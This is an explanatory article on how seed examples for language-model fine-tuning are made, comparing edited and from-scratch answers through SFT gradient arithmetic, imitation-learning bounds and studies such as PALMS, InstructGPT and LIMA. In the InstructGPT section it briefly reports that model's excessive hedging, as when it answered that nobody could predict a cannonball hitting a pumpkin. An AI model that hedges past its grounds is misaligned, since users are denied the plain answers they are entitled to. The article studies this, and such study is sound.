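# How the origin of seed examples in instruction and alignment data affects what models learn

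## Seed examples and the two ways of making them

A seed example is one of a small set of prompts with answers that developers use to teach a language model how to respond. They may train the model on the set directly, or give the set to a model as a pattern for generating a much larger dataset. Usually, someone either writes the answer from scratch, aiming for an ideal response, or edits the model's own answer to fix the part that falls short. The two versions can illustrate the same lesson with almost no words in common, so a model may not learn the same thing from both.

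### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary some probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The model writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web.

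A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built by further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Before further training, it mostly responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop.

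The further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with finished answers and train the model to give each token of those answers a higher probability, using the same objective as in pretraining. Lambert points out that they normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the calculation, so the model learns from the answers. Training therefore treats everything in an answer as correct, including the author's habits as well as the intended lesson.

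In preference training, a model learns from the difference between the answers in a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. Developers can fit a reward model to many such pairs, which then gives any answer a numerical score, or they can train the model directly on the pairs, as direct preference optimization (DPO) does. The marked answer only has to be better than the other one, so it may still be poor or even incorrect.

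In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so nobody has to supply them. A reward model or an automatic check scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly documented family of models whose assistants go through all of these methods in that order. The models also see instruction data and written-out reasoning in midtraining, a stage of 100 billion tokens that comes before SFT and still counts as part of building the base model. The "base" model has therefore already seen many instructions with answers. Because "base" is now used so loosely, "starting model" is a safer name for the model before the training in question, whether it is a raw text predictor or a finished assistant.

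### What counts as a seed

Wang and colleagues began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote without referring to existing datasets. Each task had one instruction and one worked instance. They prompted GPT-3 with a few of these tasks at a time, collected more than 52,000 new instructions with answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result. The seeds affected the fine-tuned model indirectly, through the text that GPT-3 generated from them.

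The other use is to train a model directly on a small set of examples. Lambert thinks a few thousand can change a model substantially, but he warns that the gains do not always extend to harder capabilities.

Researchers also use "seed" for less than a full example. *Icon²* (2025), a paper on synthetic preference data, lists both seed instructions and seed topics among the usual starting points. In *SearchInstruct* (2025), which concerns datasets for specialist domains, the seeds are questions, and the answers come later. A question alone gives an editor no answer to correct, so the distinction between the two ways of making an answer applies only to seeds that include one.

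### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a user asks, "Will it rain on my wedding day in Lisbon next June?", and the developer wants the model to express no more certainty than it has grounds for. The answers in the table are invented.

| Kind of answer | Text |
|---|---|
| The starting model's own | No. June is one of the driest months in Lisbon, so your wedding day will be dry. |
| Edited | Probably not. June is one of the driest months in Lisbon, so your wedding day should be dry. |
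| Rewritten | It probably won't. June is among Lisbon's driest months, so a dry wedding is likely, though nobody can promise one. |
| From scratch | Nobody can forecast a single day that far ahead. Lisbon usually gets only a couple of wet days in June, so your chances are good, but I would still line up a tent. |

An edited example is an answer from the starting model that an editor has changed only where it falls short. The editor can be a person, a program or another model. Here the faults are in "No" and "will", and fixing them takes three new words and leaves fifteen unchanged. A from-scratch example is an answer that a person or another model writes without using the starting model's answer. A rewritten example falls between the two, because the writer has an earlier draft but redoes all of it.

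The from-scratch answer also corrects the overconfidence, but it makes other changes the developer may not have wanted. It opens with a reason instead of the model's verdict, is nearly twice as long, uses the first person and mentions a tent. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object to training on complete demonstrations because the model has to imitate "many incidental choices in the demonstration" along with the correction.

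Their objection is weaker if the tent helps make the answer good. A thoughtful friend would probably mention it, but an editor who works from the model's two sentences and looks only for misplaced certainty has no reason to add it, so the edited answer is honest but still rather thin.

An answer can be edited in more than one way. In the table, the editor changes two places and keeps the rest. Yakovleva and colleagues have the editor fix only the first failure, with the smallest replacement that works, and then let the model continue from the corrected text. After "Probably not", the model might well write "should be dry" on its own. A developer must also decide whether to train on the whole corrected answer or only on the replacement, and this choice changes how a training step affects the model.

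A developer can also use the same texts in preference training, with the original as the worse answer and either the edited or the from-scratch version as the better one. If a developer shows one of the texts to a generator as an example to follow, the generator may copy the hedge, the length, the tent or all three.

### Three meanings of origin

When people discuss where an example comes from, they conflate three things: who wrote the words, what text the writer began from, and how probable the result is under the starting model.

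In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a person or a model wrote an example. In the edited Lisbon answer, the starting model wrote fifteen words and the editor three. In *SearchInstruct*, domain experts wrote some seed questions entirely by hand and worked with assistants such as GPT-4o on the ideas and wording of others. Lambert judges that synthetic answers have largely replaced human ones for SFT, because strong models now write better answers than most people can provide at scale. So even an answer written from scratch now often comes from a teacher model, meaning a model whose outputs are used to train another.

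Who wrote an example is a separate question from what text the writer started with. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on preparing data for SFT, describes a step in which the starting model reads an expert's solution and retells it in its own words, so the model is the author even though it started with the expert's text. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on the language model Motif 3, describes corrections based on another model's errors. Its developers used a preliminary model to find decisions that tended to go wrong and obtained corrected actions for related cases. They then trained the final model from the pretrained checkpoint on those corrections and on complete solutions. The final model therefore learned from corrections chosen to address the preliminary model's weaknesses.

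Probability under the starting model, given by the formula above, is the only one of the three that enters the training calculation directly. Since each factor is at most one, a long answer is nearly always less probable than a short one, so a fair comparison uses the average per token. For whole datasets, the usual measure is KL divergence, which is the log probability of text under the distribution it was drawn from minus its log probability under the other distribution, averaged over that text. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

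These three can conflict. Someone who answers "What is the capital of France?" from scratch writes "Paris", as the starting model would. An editor can insert a single word that the model would almost never use at that spot.

Still, a typical order exists, and the other kinds of training data fit into it:

- The starting model's unedited samples lie closest, since they are by construction what it tends to write. They also repeat its faults unless someone selects among them.
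- Edited examples come next, with most of their text intact and a few improbable words.
- Rewritten examples vary with the writer. A retelling by the starting model itself probably stays near. A stronger model's rewrite of the same draft drifts further, and Yakovleva and colleagues note that it narrows the mismatch but still imposes a complete text.
- Answers that another model or a person composes from scratch usually lie furthest out. Which of the two is further depends on the case: a teacher from the same family of models may sound much like the starting model, and a person with a marked style will not.

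*Mind the Gap* uses a similar order of preference to choose each training answer. If one of the model's own samples solves the problem, the method uses that sample. If none does, it uses a correct retelling of the expert's text, and it uses the original text only if there is no correct retelling.

The older terms for the two ends of this scale are on-policy data, which is sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data, which comes from elsewhere. Lambert distinguishes a strict use of "on-policy", which covers only text from the current version of the model, from a looser one that also includes text from the checkpoint at which the training stage began. An edited example fits neither term well, because it is mostly on-policy text with a few off-policy tokens. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the case for each kind of data in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey that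 sorts training methods by where their text comes from. Off-policy data can introduce behaviour that the model would not yet produce reliably by itself, while on-policy data improves what the model does in the situations it actually gets into.

### The open question

A clean test of whether models learn different things from edited answers and from-scratch answers would keep the prompt and the intended lesson the same. It would also have the same person or model write both versions, to the same standard and at a similar length, and train the same starting model on each. Otherwise, a strong teacher's fresh answers might beat a simple script's edits only because the teacher is more capable. Tests of this kind are hard to find. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found that direct comparisons between ways of generating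 data were scarce because each method came with its own seeds, models, prompts and filters.

Lambert argues that preference data should be on-policy but that instruction data need not be, partly because developers apply it directly to a base model and partly because the SFT objective does not compare answers. This is persuasive for a true base model, because the output of an untuned GPT-3 gives an editor very little worth keeping. It is less persuasive when the starting model already gives decent answers, which may now be the usual case given how early instruction data enters training in Olmo 3.

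Cost is one reason the origin of seed examples matters. Wang and colleagues observe that writing instruction data takes creativity to come up with the tasks and expertise to solve them. Lambert remarks that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Editing an answer is presumably somewhere between the two in difficulty. Lambert gives prices only for preference judgements, not for written answers, but they show the range. A human judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Edits are also less reusable than well-made answers written from scratch, because an edit repairs a fault that the next model may not have.

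Editing a model's answer may also have fewer side effects than writing one from scratch. Training can cause forgetting, the loss of skills or facts that a model had before, and learning from an answer written from scratch requires many changes unrelated to what the example is meant to teach. An edited answer requires fewer changes, but only experiments can show whether it also causes less forgetting.

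How seed examples are made matters most when they teach a value, such as honesty about uncertainty. Developers may have only a small set of examples for that value, and gaps in the set can carry over to a larger dataset built from it. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that expanded datasets often inherit the limited variety of their seeds. An answer written from scratch can express an ideal that no edit of the model's own answer would reach, but the model may learn the prose style and miss the ideal. An edited answer may retain flaws that the editor overlooked. If the Lisbon answer had also contained a false claim about the climate, an editor who checked only for overconfidence would have left it in, and SFT on the whole answer would have made the model more likely to repeat the claim.

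## What one training step changes

SFT raises the probability of the tokens in an answer. Tokens that the starting model would rarely write change it much more than tokens it already expects, which have little effect. An edited answer has few improbable tokens, while a from-scratch answer usually has many. The same lesson can therefore make up a large part of the training signal in an edited answer but very little of it in a from-scratch one.

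### The push on a single token

At each position, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If z_k is the logit of token k, the probability of that token is

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The SFT loss at that position is −log p_y, where y is the token in the example answer. Written in logits, this is −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j). The derivative of log Σ_j exp(z_j) with respect to z_k is p_k, and the −z_y contributes −1 for the answer's own token. The gradient on each logit is therefore the model's probability minus the target probability:

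∂L/∂z_k = p_k − Q_k

In SFT, the target Q is 1 for the answer's token and 0 for every other token. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) bases a general account of fine-tuning on this formula, because it also holds for targets that spread probability over several tokens. A training step moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient.

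Suppose the model opens its answer to the question about rain at a Lisbon wedding with "No" 90% of the time, "Probably" 2% of the time and something else otherwise. The edited answer opens with "Probably". The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is −0.98 for "Probably", +0.90 for "No" and +0.08 for all other openings together. If a step subtracted these amounts from the logits, the probability of "Probably" would rise from 0.02 to about 0.11 and that of "No" would fall from 0.90 to about 0.73. Training on the original "No" gives that token a gradient of only −0.10, and the same kind of step would raise its probability from 0.90 to about 0.91. SFT on the edited answer lowers the probability of "No" because the probabilities must add up to one, even though nobody has marked "No" as wrong, whereas preference training uses the rejected answer explicitly.

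*On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines about training small models with the help of large ones, gives the same rule in words: the small model moves towards each token in proportion to how unlikely the model was to produce it. However, the gradient has an upper limit, so a token with probability 0.02 and one with probability 0.0001 get nearly the same gradient, although the rarer token has more than twice the loss.

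Training changes the model's weights, and the same weights produce the logits at every position of every answer. Updates that recur across examples therefore add up, while conflicting updates partly cancel. The gradients on the logits measure the training signal from an example, but they do not fully determine how the trained model behaves.

### The same correction in two answers

This example uses invented probabilities for a 40-token answer in which two tokens carry the correction. In the edited version, the starting model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of the 38 tokens it wrote and 0.02 to each of the two new ones. In the from-scratch version, the author chose all 40 tokens. The model again gives each of the two correction tokens 0.02, but it gives each of the other 38 only 0.25.

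A token's loss is −ln p, where p is the model's probability for that token. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 1.39 when p is 0.25 and 3.91 when p is 0.02. The size of the token's gradient is 1 − p. The last row of the table applies the edited answer's numbers to a much longer text.

| Answer | Total loss | Summed gradient size | Correction's share of loss | Correction's share of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
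| Edited, 40 tokens | 11.8 | 5.8 | 66% | 34% |
| From scratch, 40 tokens | 60.5 | 30.5 | 13% | 6% |
| Edited, 2,000 tokens | 218.3 | 201.8 | 4% | 1% |

The two correcting tokens contribute the same total gradient signal, 1.96, in every row. The from-scratch answer produces about five times as much signal overall as the edited one, but 94% of that comes from words other than the correction. Common optimizers such as AdamW rescale gradients, so the correction's share of the signal probably matters more than the total.

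The 94% is wasted only if the developer did not want the model to learn the rest of the answer too.

### Two tokens in two thousand

Models that reason at length before answering often write thousands of tokens, and a correction can be tiny by comparison. In Yakovleva and colleagues' work, corrected spans averaged fewer than two tokens. If two tokens are edited in a trace of 2,000, the correction accounts for about 1% of the summed gradient.

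Developers can avoid this dilution by masking the loss, which means computing it only on the edited tokens. The rest of the trace stays in the context, so the model still learns what to write after its own preceding text. The mask raises each edited token's weight in the average loss from 1/2,000 to 1/2.

A mask also removes anything that would keep the rest of the model's behaviour from changing. Yakovleva and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model on the continuation tokens, which are the text between edits. They average the edit loss over the edited tokens and the penalty over the continuation tokens, then weight the two averages equally so that a longer trace does not reduce the weight of the correction. A model trained on every token of the same traces followed the instructions much less reliably.

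### Why the model's own text mostly cancels

The 1,998 unedited tokens account for 99% of the gradient by size, but much of that has no consistent direction. Suppose that at some position the model writes "dry" with probability 0.9 and "sunny" with probability 0.1. On average, nine of ten samples contain "dry", and each pushes the logit of "dry" up by 0.1. The tenth contains "sunny" and pushes it down by 0.9, so the pushes add up to zero.

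This holds for any distribution. If the model samples the tokens from its own probabilities, the average target is p, and the average gradient is p − p = 0. In a proof about weighted losses, Xie and colleagues use the closely related fact that training a model towards a frozen copy of its current distribution produces no gradient. The cancellation requires sampling at temperature 1 (using the model's probabilities as they are), unfiltered samples, and weights that have not changed since sampling.

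Suppose an editor goes through many sampled answers to the Lisbon question, changes every opening "No" to "Probably" and leaves all the other openings alone. In the average target, "Probably" has probability 0.92, "No" has zero, and every other opening keeps the probability it had. The average gradient at that position is therefore zero except on "No" and "Probably". The direction of the first step comes from the edits, and the unedited text adds only noise.

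The noise can still do harm. If a sampled answer contains a false claim, the dataset may lack the samples that would push the model away from it. A seed set with one answer per prompt allows little averaging. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on the model's own outputs, and its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell. The company attributes the drop to random variation between batches, which moves the model slightly, so that the fixed dataset no longer matches it.

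After the first step, the old samples also begin to pull the model back. If its distribution has moved from p to p′, their average gradient is p′ − p, which is zero only when the model returns to p. Thinking Machines used this effect deliberately when training Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, mixing in chat answers from the original Qwen3-8B to preserve the model's chat behaviour. Yakovleva and colleagues point out that the unedited text has a similar anchoring effect in full-trace training. This can limit forgetting, but it may also slow the intended change where that change should alter the surrounding text.

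### When unedited text does change the model

Selecting among the model's answers breaks the cancellation even if nobody edits them. Suppose the model opens with "No" 70% of the time and "Probably" 30% of the time, and a checker accepts 20% of the answers that open with "No" and 80% of those that open with "Probably". Among the accepted answers, 63% open with "Probably". The average gradient on that token is 0.30 − 0.63 = −0.33, which pushes the model substantially towards "Probably". Editing procedures often involve some selection too. For example, Yakovleva and colleagues discard a trace if it still breaks the instruction after ten rounds of editing.

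Original text that the editor keeps after an edit is another exception. "Your wedding day will be dry" may have been a natural continuation when the model wrote it after "No", but after "Probably not" the model might give "will" a probability of only 0.3. An editor who changes the opening and leaves "will" in place trains the model to hedge and then state flatly that the day will be dry. Yakovleva and colleagues avoid this by resampling the text after each edit.

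Their sampling settings also depart from the ideal case. They sampled at temperature 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely, and excluded the least probable tokens. At that temperature, a token with probability 0.9 and only one alternative appears about 97.5% of the time. Training on all of the resulting text would sharpen the model's distribution as well as teach it the correction.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, show how large such an effect can be. They had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, with altered temperature and truncation. They then fine-tuned each model on its own solutions, removing only empty answers and one-line stubs and never checking whether a solution worked. All six models improved. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's single-attempt score on LiveCodeBench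 v6, a programming benchmark, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Without training, changing the original model's temperature only moved its score between 41.3% and 43.5%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to a difference between positions in code. At some positions, such as the value after "if n ==", only one token is right, yet the model still gives some probability to many wrong ones. At others, such as the start of a function, several approaches would work. Truncation removes unlikely tokens from the training samples, while a high temperature keeps the samples varied among the plausible ones. Fine-tuning on these samples changes the model's probabilities differently at the two kinds of position, which no single temperature can do.

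An experiment with edited traces therefore needs a control model trained on unedited samples drawn with the same settings. Without one, some of the apparent benefit of the edits could come from the sampling.

### Mistakes that an expert never makes

The discussion so far has treated the text before each token as given. But when a model writes an answer, that text includes its own earlier choices, good and bad. Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert, have long studied this problem.

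In their terms, the learner is in some state and must choose an action. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier result about learners that train only on an expert's demonstrations. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Over T steps, its expected total cost J satisfies

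J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

as long as each step costs between 0 and 1. The chance of making a mistake somewhere is at most about Tε, and a mistake can take the learner into a state that no demonstration covered, where it may get all the remaining steps wrong. That gives up to T further errors, hence the square. This is a worst case, but some problems do show quadratic growth.

The bound becomes linear if the learner's error rate is ε in the states that the learner itself visits:

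J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 500, ε = 0.001 and u = 3, the quadratic bound allows 250 units of extra cost and the linear bound allows 1.5. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, in which case the linear bound is no better than the quadratic one.

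Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to get the linear bound. The algorithm first trains the learner on expert demonstrations. In each round after that, the learner acts by itself, the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, the learner from at least one round meets the linear bound, plus a constant, where ε is now the error of the best single policy on all the collected states. The proof requires a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy. Ross and colleagues obtain one by assuming a strongly convex loss, an assumption that neural networks do not satisfy.

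In a test of DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated steering around a track the kart could fall off. More demonstration laps did not help the ordinary learner, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary learner often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The test closest to language was handwriting recognition, where the program used its previous letter to help predict the next. The program got 83.6% of characters right when trained with the correct previous letter and 85.5% when trained with DAgger, a much smaller gain than in the games.

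An answer written from scratch is like an expert lap because it covers the states its author reaches, whereas an edit corrects the model in a state it reached by itself. Yakovleva and colleagues compare DAgger with the version of their method that keeps collecting new edits as the model changes. A fixed set of edits corresponds only to an early round of DAgger and may not cover the mistakes the model makes after training.

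DAgger also leaves the learner's mistake in place and asks the expert what to do next, whereas an editor removes the mistake before the text continues. Edited answers can therefore teach a model to avoid an error without teaching it how to recover from one. On-policy distillation, as Thinking Machines describes it, is closer to DAgger in this respect, because a teacher model scores every token of the student's uncorrected text. In one of the company's examples, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher heavily penalizes the phrases where the reasoning goes wrong but gives the final answer almost no penalty, because it follows predictably from the earlier text.

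The mathematical case against expert demonstrations is weaker than the two bounds suggest. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study learners that train on demonstrations with the log loss, which is the loss used in SFT. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the learner is capable of representing the expert exactly, then with probability at least 1 − δ the shortfall in total reward is at most

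8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. If each step can earn up to one unit, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with length. This requires the learner to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. The proof works because the learner and the expert follow the same path until their first disagreement, so it is enough to bound the chance that they ever disagree. Under these conditions, no method that queries the expert interactively can do better for every set of policies.

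Foster and colleagues found the predicted independence from length in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, after scaling the rewards to remove the effect of length. Their results on text generation were less clear. The assumptions fit seed examples badly. A person does not always continue a sentence in the same way, and Foster and colleagues prove that when experts vary, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the length. A small model may also be unable to represent a much stronger author. DAgger gives a good reason to collect corrections in the model's own states, but it does not prove that edited answers are always better than answers written from scratch.

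### When a token is improbable for a good reason

A correction has to use tokens that the model would otherwise avoid, and so does a typo. The gradient p − Q treats them alike. Xie and colleagues propose to deal with this by choosing the target distribution explicitly:

Q = γ × (the answer's token) + (1 − γ) × (a distribution over alternatives)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that training gives to the token in the answer. Ordinary SFT sets γ to 1 everywhere. A masked edit loss sets γ to 1 on the edited tokens and 0 elsewhere. Where γ is 0, the target is the model's current distribution, so the unedited positions produce no gradient.

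Several recent methods set γ to the model's probability for the token, on the theory that a very improbable token is probably noise or one of many acceptable choices. The gradient on the answer's token then has size p(1 − p). In the 40-token edited answer, this would reduce the correction's share from 34% to about 1%.

Xie and colleagues warn that a low probability may mean either that the label is doubtful or that the model lacks the knowledge the example should teach. Their experiments show both possibilities. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math on one set of mathematics solutions, average accuracy was 16.7% with ordinary SFT and 32.9% with the probability-weighted version. On medical questions with LLaMA-3.1-8B, ordinary SFT did better, at 47.4% against 38.6%. The order reversed for a larger mathematics model on another dataset and for a different model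 on the medical questions, so the subject alone does not determine which method works better.

Their own method, Target-SFT, gives improbable tokens less weight and assigns the rest to a blend of the model's distribution and a teacher's. It had the highest average in all ten combinations of model and dataset, beating the next best method by 0.2 to 5.1 points. The teacher can support an improbable token that the model should learn, but this only helps if the teacher's predictions are better than the model's.

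Comparing an edited example with its original identifies the tokens that somebody changed on purpose, which neither the model's probabilities nor a finished from-scratch answer can do. In the from-scratch Lisbon answer, the caution about forecasts and the mention of the tent may be equally improbable, and nothing shows which is the intended lesson and which is the author's taste. A developer can give full trust to the edited tokens and little to the rest, but then an editor's errors also get full trust. If the model would rarely write the wrong token, that token also gets close to the largest push that SFT can give.

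## Examples written from scratch

Before anyone can write an answer from scratch, the developer has to decide what a good answer looks like. The writer has to choose the length, tone and order of points, and SFT then treats each choice as correct. An editor inherits these from the starting model's draft and only has to find what is wrong with it.

### Eighty answers for a set of values

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) describe how they fine-tuned GPT-3 at OpenAI to handle sensitive questions according to values they had set out in advance. They used only 80 questions with answers.

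Solaiman and Dennison began by writing a position on each of eight topics. On human characteristics, for example, they wanted the model to oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and to treat attractiveness as subjective. They then wrote 70 questions on broad subjects such as history and technology, and ten on topics where the model had done badly. For each of those ten, they also wrote an outline of the answer, which the model never saw, and a professional writer turned the outlines into prose. The writer had no outlines for the broad questions, so they checked those answers against their positions and changed them where necessary.

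Their style guidelines called for "encyclopedic" answers with no first person, contractions or anecdotes. The first sentence had to give a simplified answer and the last had to sum up. These style rules don't concern the values. Under the guidelines, writers also had to rewrite an answer supplied to them, whose source the guidelines don't identify, so some of the 80 examples may be rewrites.

The writer's judgement also mattered. One question came from someone whose spouse had hit them and who wanted to cover the scar. The outline said to refer requests for medical advice to a licensed professional. The writer instead raised the possibility that the person was in danger and gave the number of a domestic violence hotline. This is a better answer than the outline called for, and an editor correcting a draft about scars might not have thought of it.

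Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes on the 80 examples. They trained control models on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia. Three people, who did not know which model had written each answer, rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched the positions. The values-targeted models did better in every category, and the largest models gained most. The average rating rose from 2.38 to 3.58 on politics but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Automatic toxicity scores also fell. The control models' scores were between those of the original and values-targeted models, so well-written prose probably accounts for part of that improvement.

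Only six of the 40 test questions resembled a training question, so the models had generalized beyond the 80 answers they were trained on. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the models were drawing on pretraining text that already expressed the desired values.

The models also picked up the form of the examples. In preliminary trials, their punctuation and answer length mostly matched the training answers after about 60 examples. One of the researchers wrote the answers for the first version of the dataset herself. Solaiman and Dennison considered her samples substandard, and the model's output was no better. It also seemed more biased. The final version had unintended effects too. When they asked the largest model to complete "Muslims are", the most common descriptive word changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual".

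### InstructGPT's demonstrations

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used from-scratch answers on a larger scale for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. For part of the test, candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and the researchers looked for an average grade of about six out of seven. The contractors then wrote answers ("demonstrations" in the paper) for about 13,000 training prompts. They had also written nearly nine-tenths of those prompts, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers.

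The contractors preferred answers from GPT-3 fine-tuned on the demonstrations to those from the original GPT-3, even when the original had a carefully chosen prompt. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on far larger datasets, using about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. The resulting models won less than a third of their comparisons with the demonstration-trained model. Customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, while the public collections were full of classification and short factual questions.

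The demonstrations were short, with a median of 18 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. In a separate test on toxic text, the model trained on demonstrations wrote the least toxic continuations, but they were also the least plausible, and raters liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues think the model may have been writing very short or degenerate responses. The short demonstrations are a plausible cause, though only a comparison with longer ones could confirm it.

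InstructGPT also tended to hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. This habit may not have come from the demonstrations, because the final model had also gone through reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues had told their contractors to reward humility about knowledge, and they suspect the contractors ranked hedged answers too highly as a result.

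### A thousand curated examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how few examples would be enough. They fine-tuned Meta's pretrained LLaMa 65B on 1,000 prompts with answers. They wrote only a fifth of the answers themselves, so LIMA is only partly a test of handwritten data.

| Source of the answers | Examples | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 400 | about 527 |
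| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 | 274 |
| An existing dataset of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 | 334 |

LIMA aimed for varied prompts and uniform answers. The researchers removed Stack Exchange answers that were in the first person, shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096. In the wikiHow articles, they replaced the usual opening "This article" with "The following answer". Many of the answers they wrote themselves acknowledge the question before answering it, because a consistent format had improved the model in early trials.

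Crowd workers compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, and both were leading systems in April 2023. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised the average helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale, but using up to 16 times as many examples made no difference.

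Small additions had large effects. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn conversations, the share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Six examples with prescribed structures enabled LIMA to write a marketing plan with the requested sections, although none of the six was a marketing plan. The original training set contained 13 refusals of harmful or offensive requests. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It is hard to tell how much the refusals contributed, because there was no comparison model trained without them.

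LIMA learned the format of its training answers along with their helpfulness. One training answer, to someone nervous about a first academic conference, opens with sympathy, introduces and lists some tips, and ends with reassurance about what is important to remember. LIMA's own answer to a parent whose daughter finds her classmates boring follows the same steps in the same order. That may be a pleasant way to give advice, but these examples give a model little evidence that other ways are equally good.

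### Is it only style?

Zhou and colleagues concluded more generally that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If this is right, a small set of from-scratch examples works by selecting a way of responding that the model already has.

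A surprising result in both InstructGPT and LIMA fits this view. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on the demonstrations 16 times over. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting unseen demonstrations, yet people preferred the answers of models trained for longer. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern in LIMA with unseen Stack Exchange answers. The examples apparently helped in some way other than teaching the model to predict another author's exact words. But the prediction loss also rises when a model becomes overconfident, so this is weak evidence about what the model learned.

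In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how training a base model into an assistant changes its next-token predictions. They had the assistant answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the prompt and the assistant's text so far, and checked where it ranked the assistant's next token. For Llama 2 and its chat version, the base model ranked the assistant's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The tokens whose rankings differed most were often words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", and the differences were largest near the start of an answer.

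Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without any training. They put three examples and general instructions in the base model's prompt. The example answers affirm the question, go through numbered points in detail and end with a summary that includes safety disclaimers. On the researchers' own test set, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat their fine-tuned versions.

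These results show that the assistants differed from their base models at few positions, but not that the differences were only stylistic. Lin and colleagues count words of refusal and caution, such as "sorry" and "cannot", as stylistic tokens, but a model that begins with "sorry" may be about to refuse the request. In the Lisbon example, the entire lesson about honesty is in one small change of wording, from "No" to "Probably". The comparison also favors the base model, because it always continues from text that the assistant has written. None of the three assistants had been trained only on human answers written from scratch, so the token counts apply to such data only by analogy.

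How researchers measure success is also a problem. Wolfe points out in *Data is the Foundation of Language Models* that earlier models trained to imitate ChatGPT impressed human raters by copying its style but lacked its factual accuracy. LIMA's main evaluation also relied on crowd workers. If they reward style, a dataset that teaches style will look sufficient whether or not it is.

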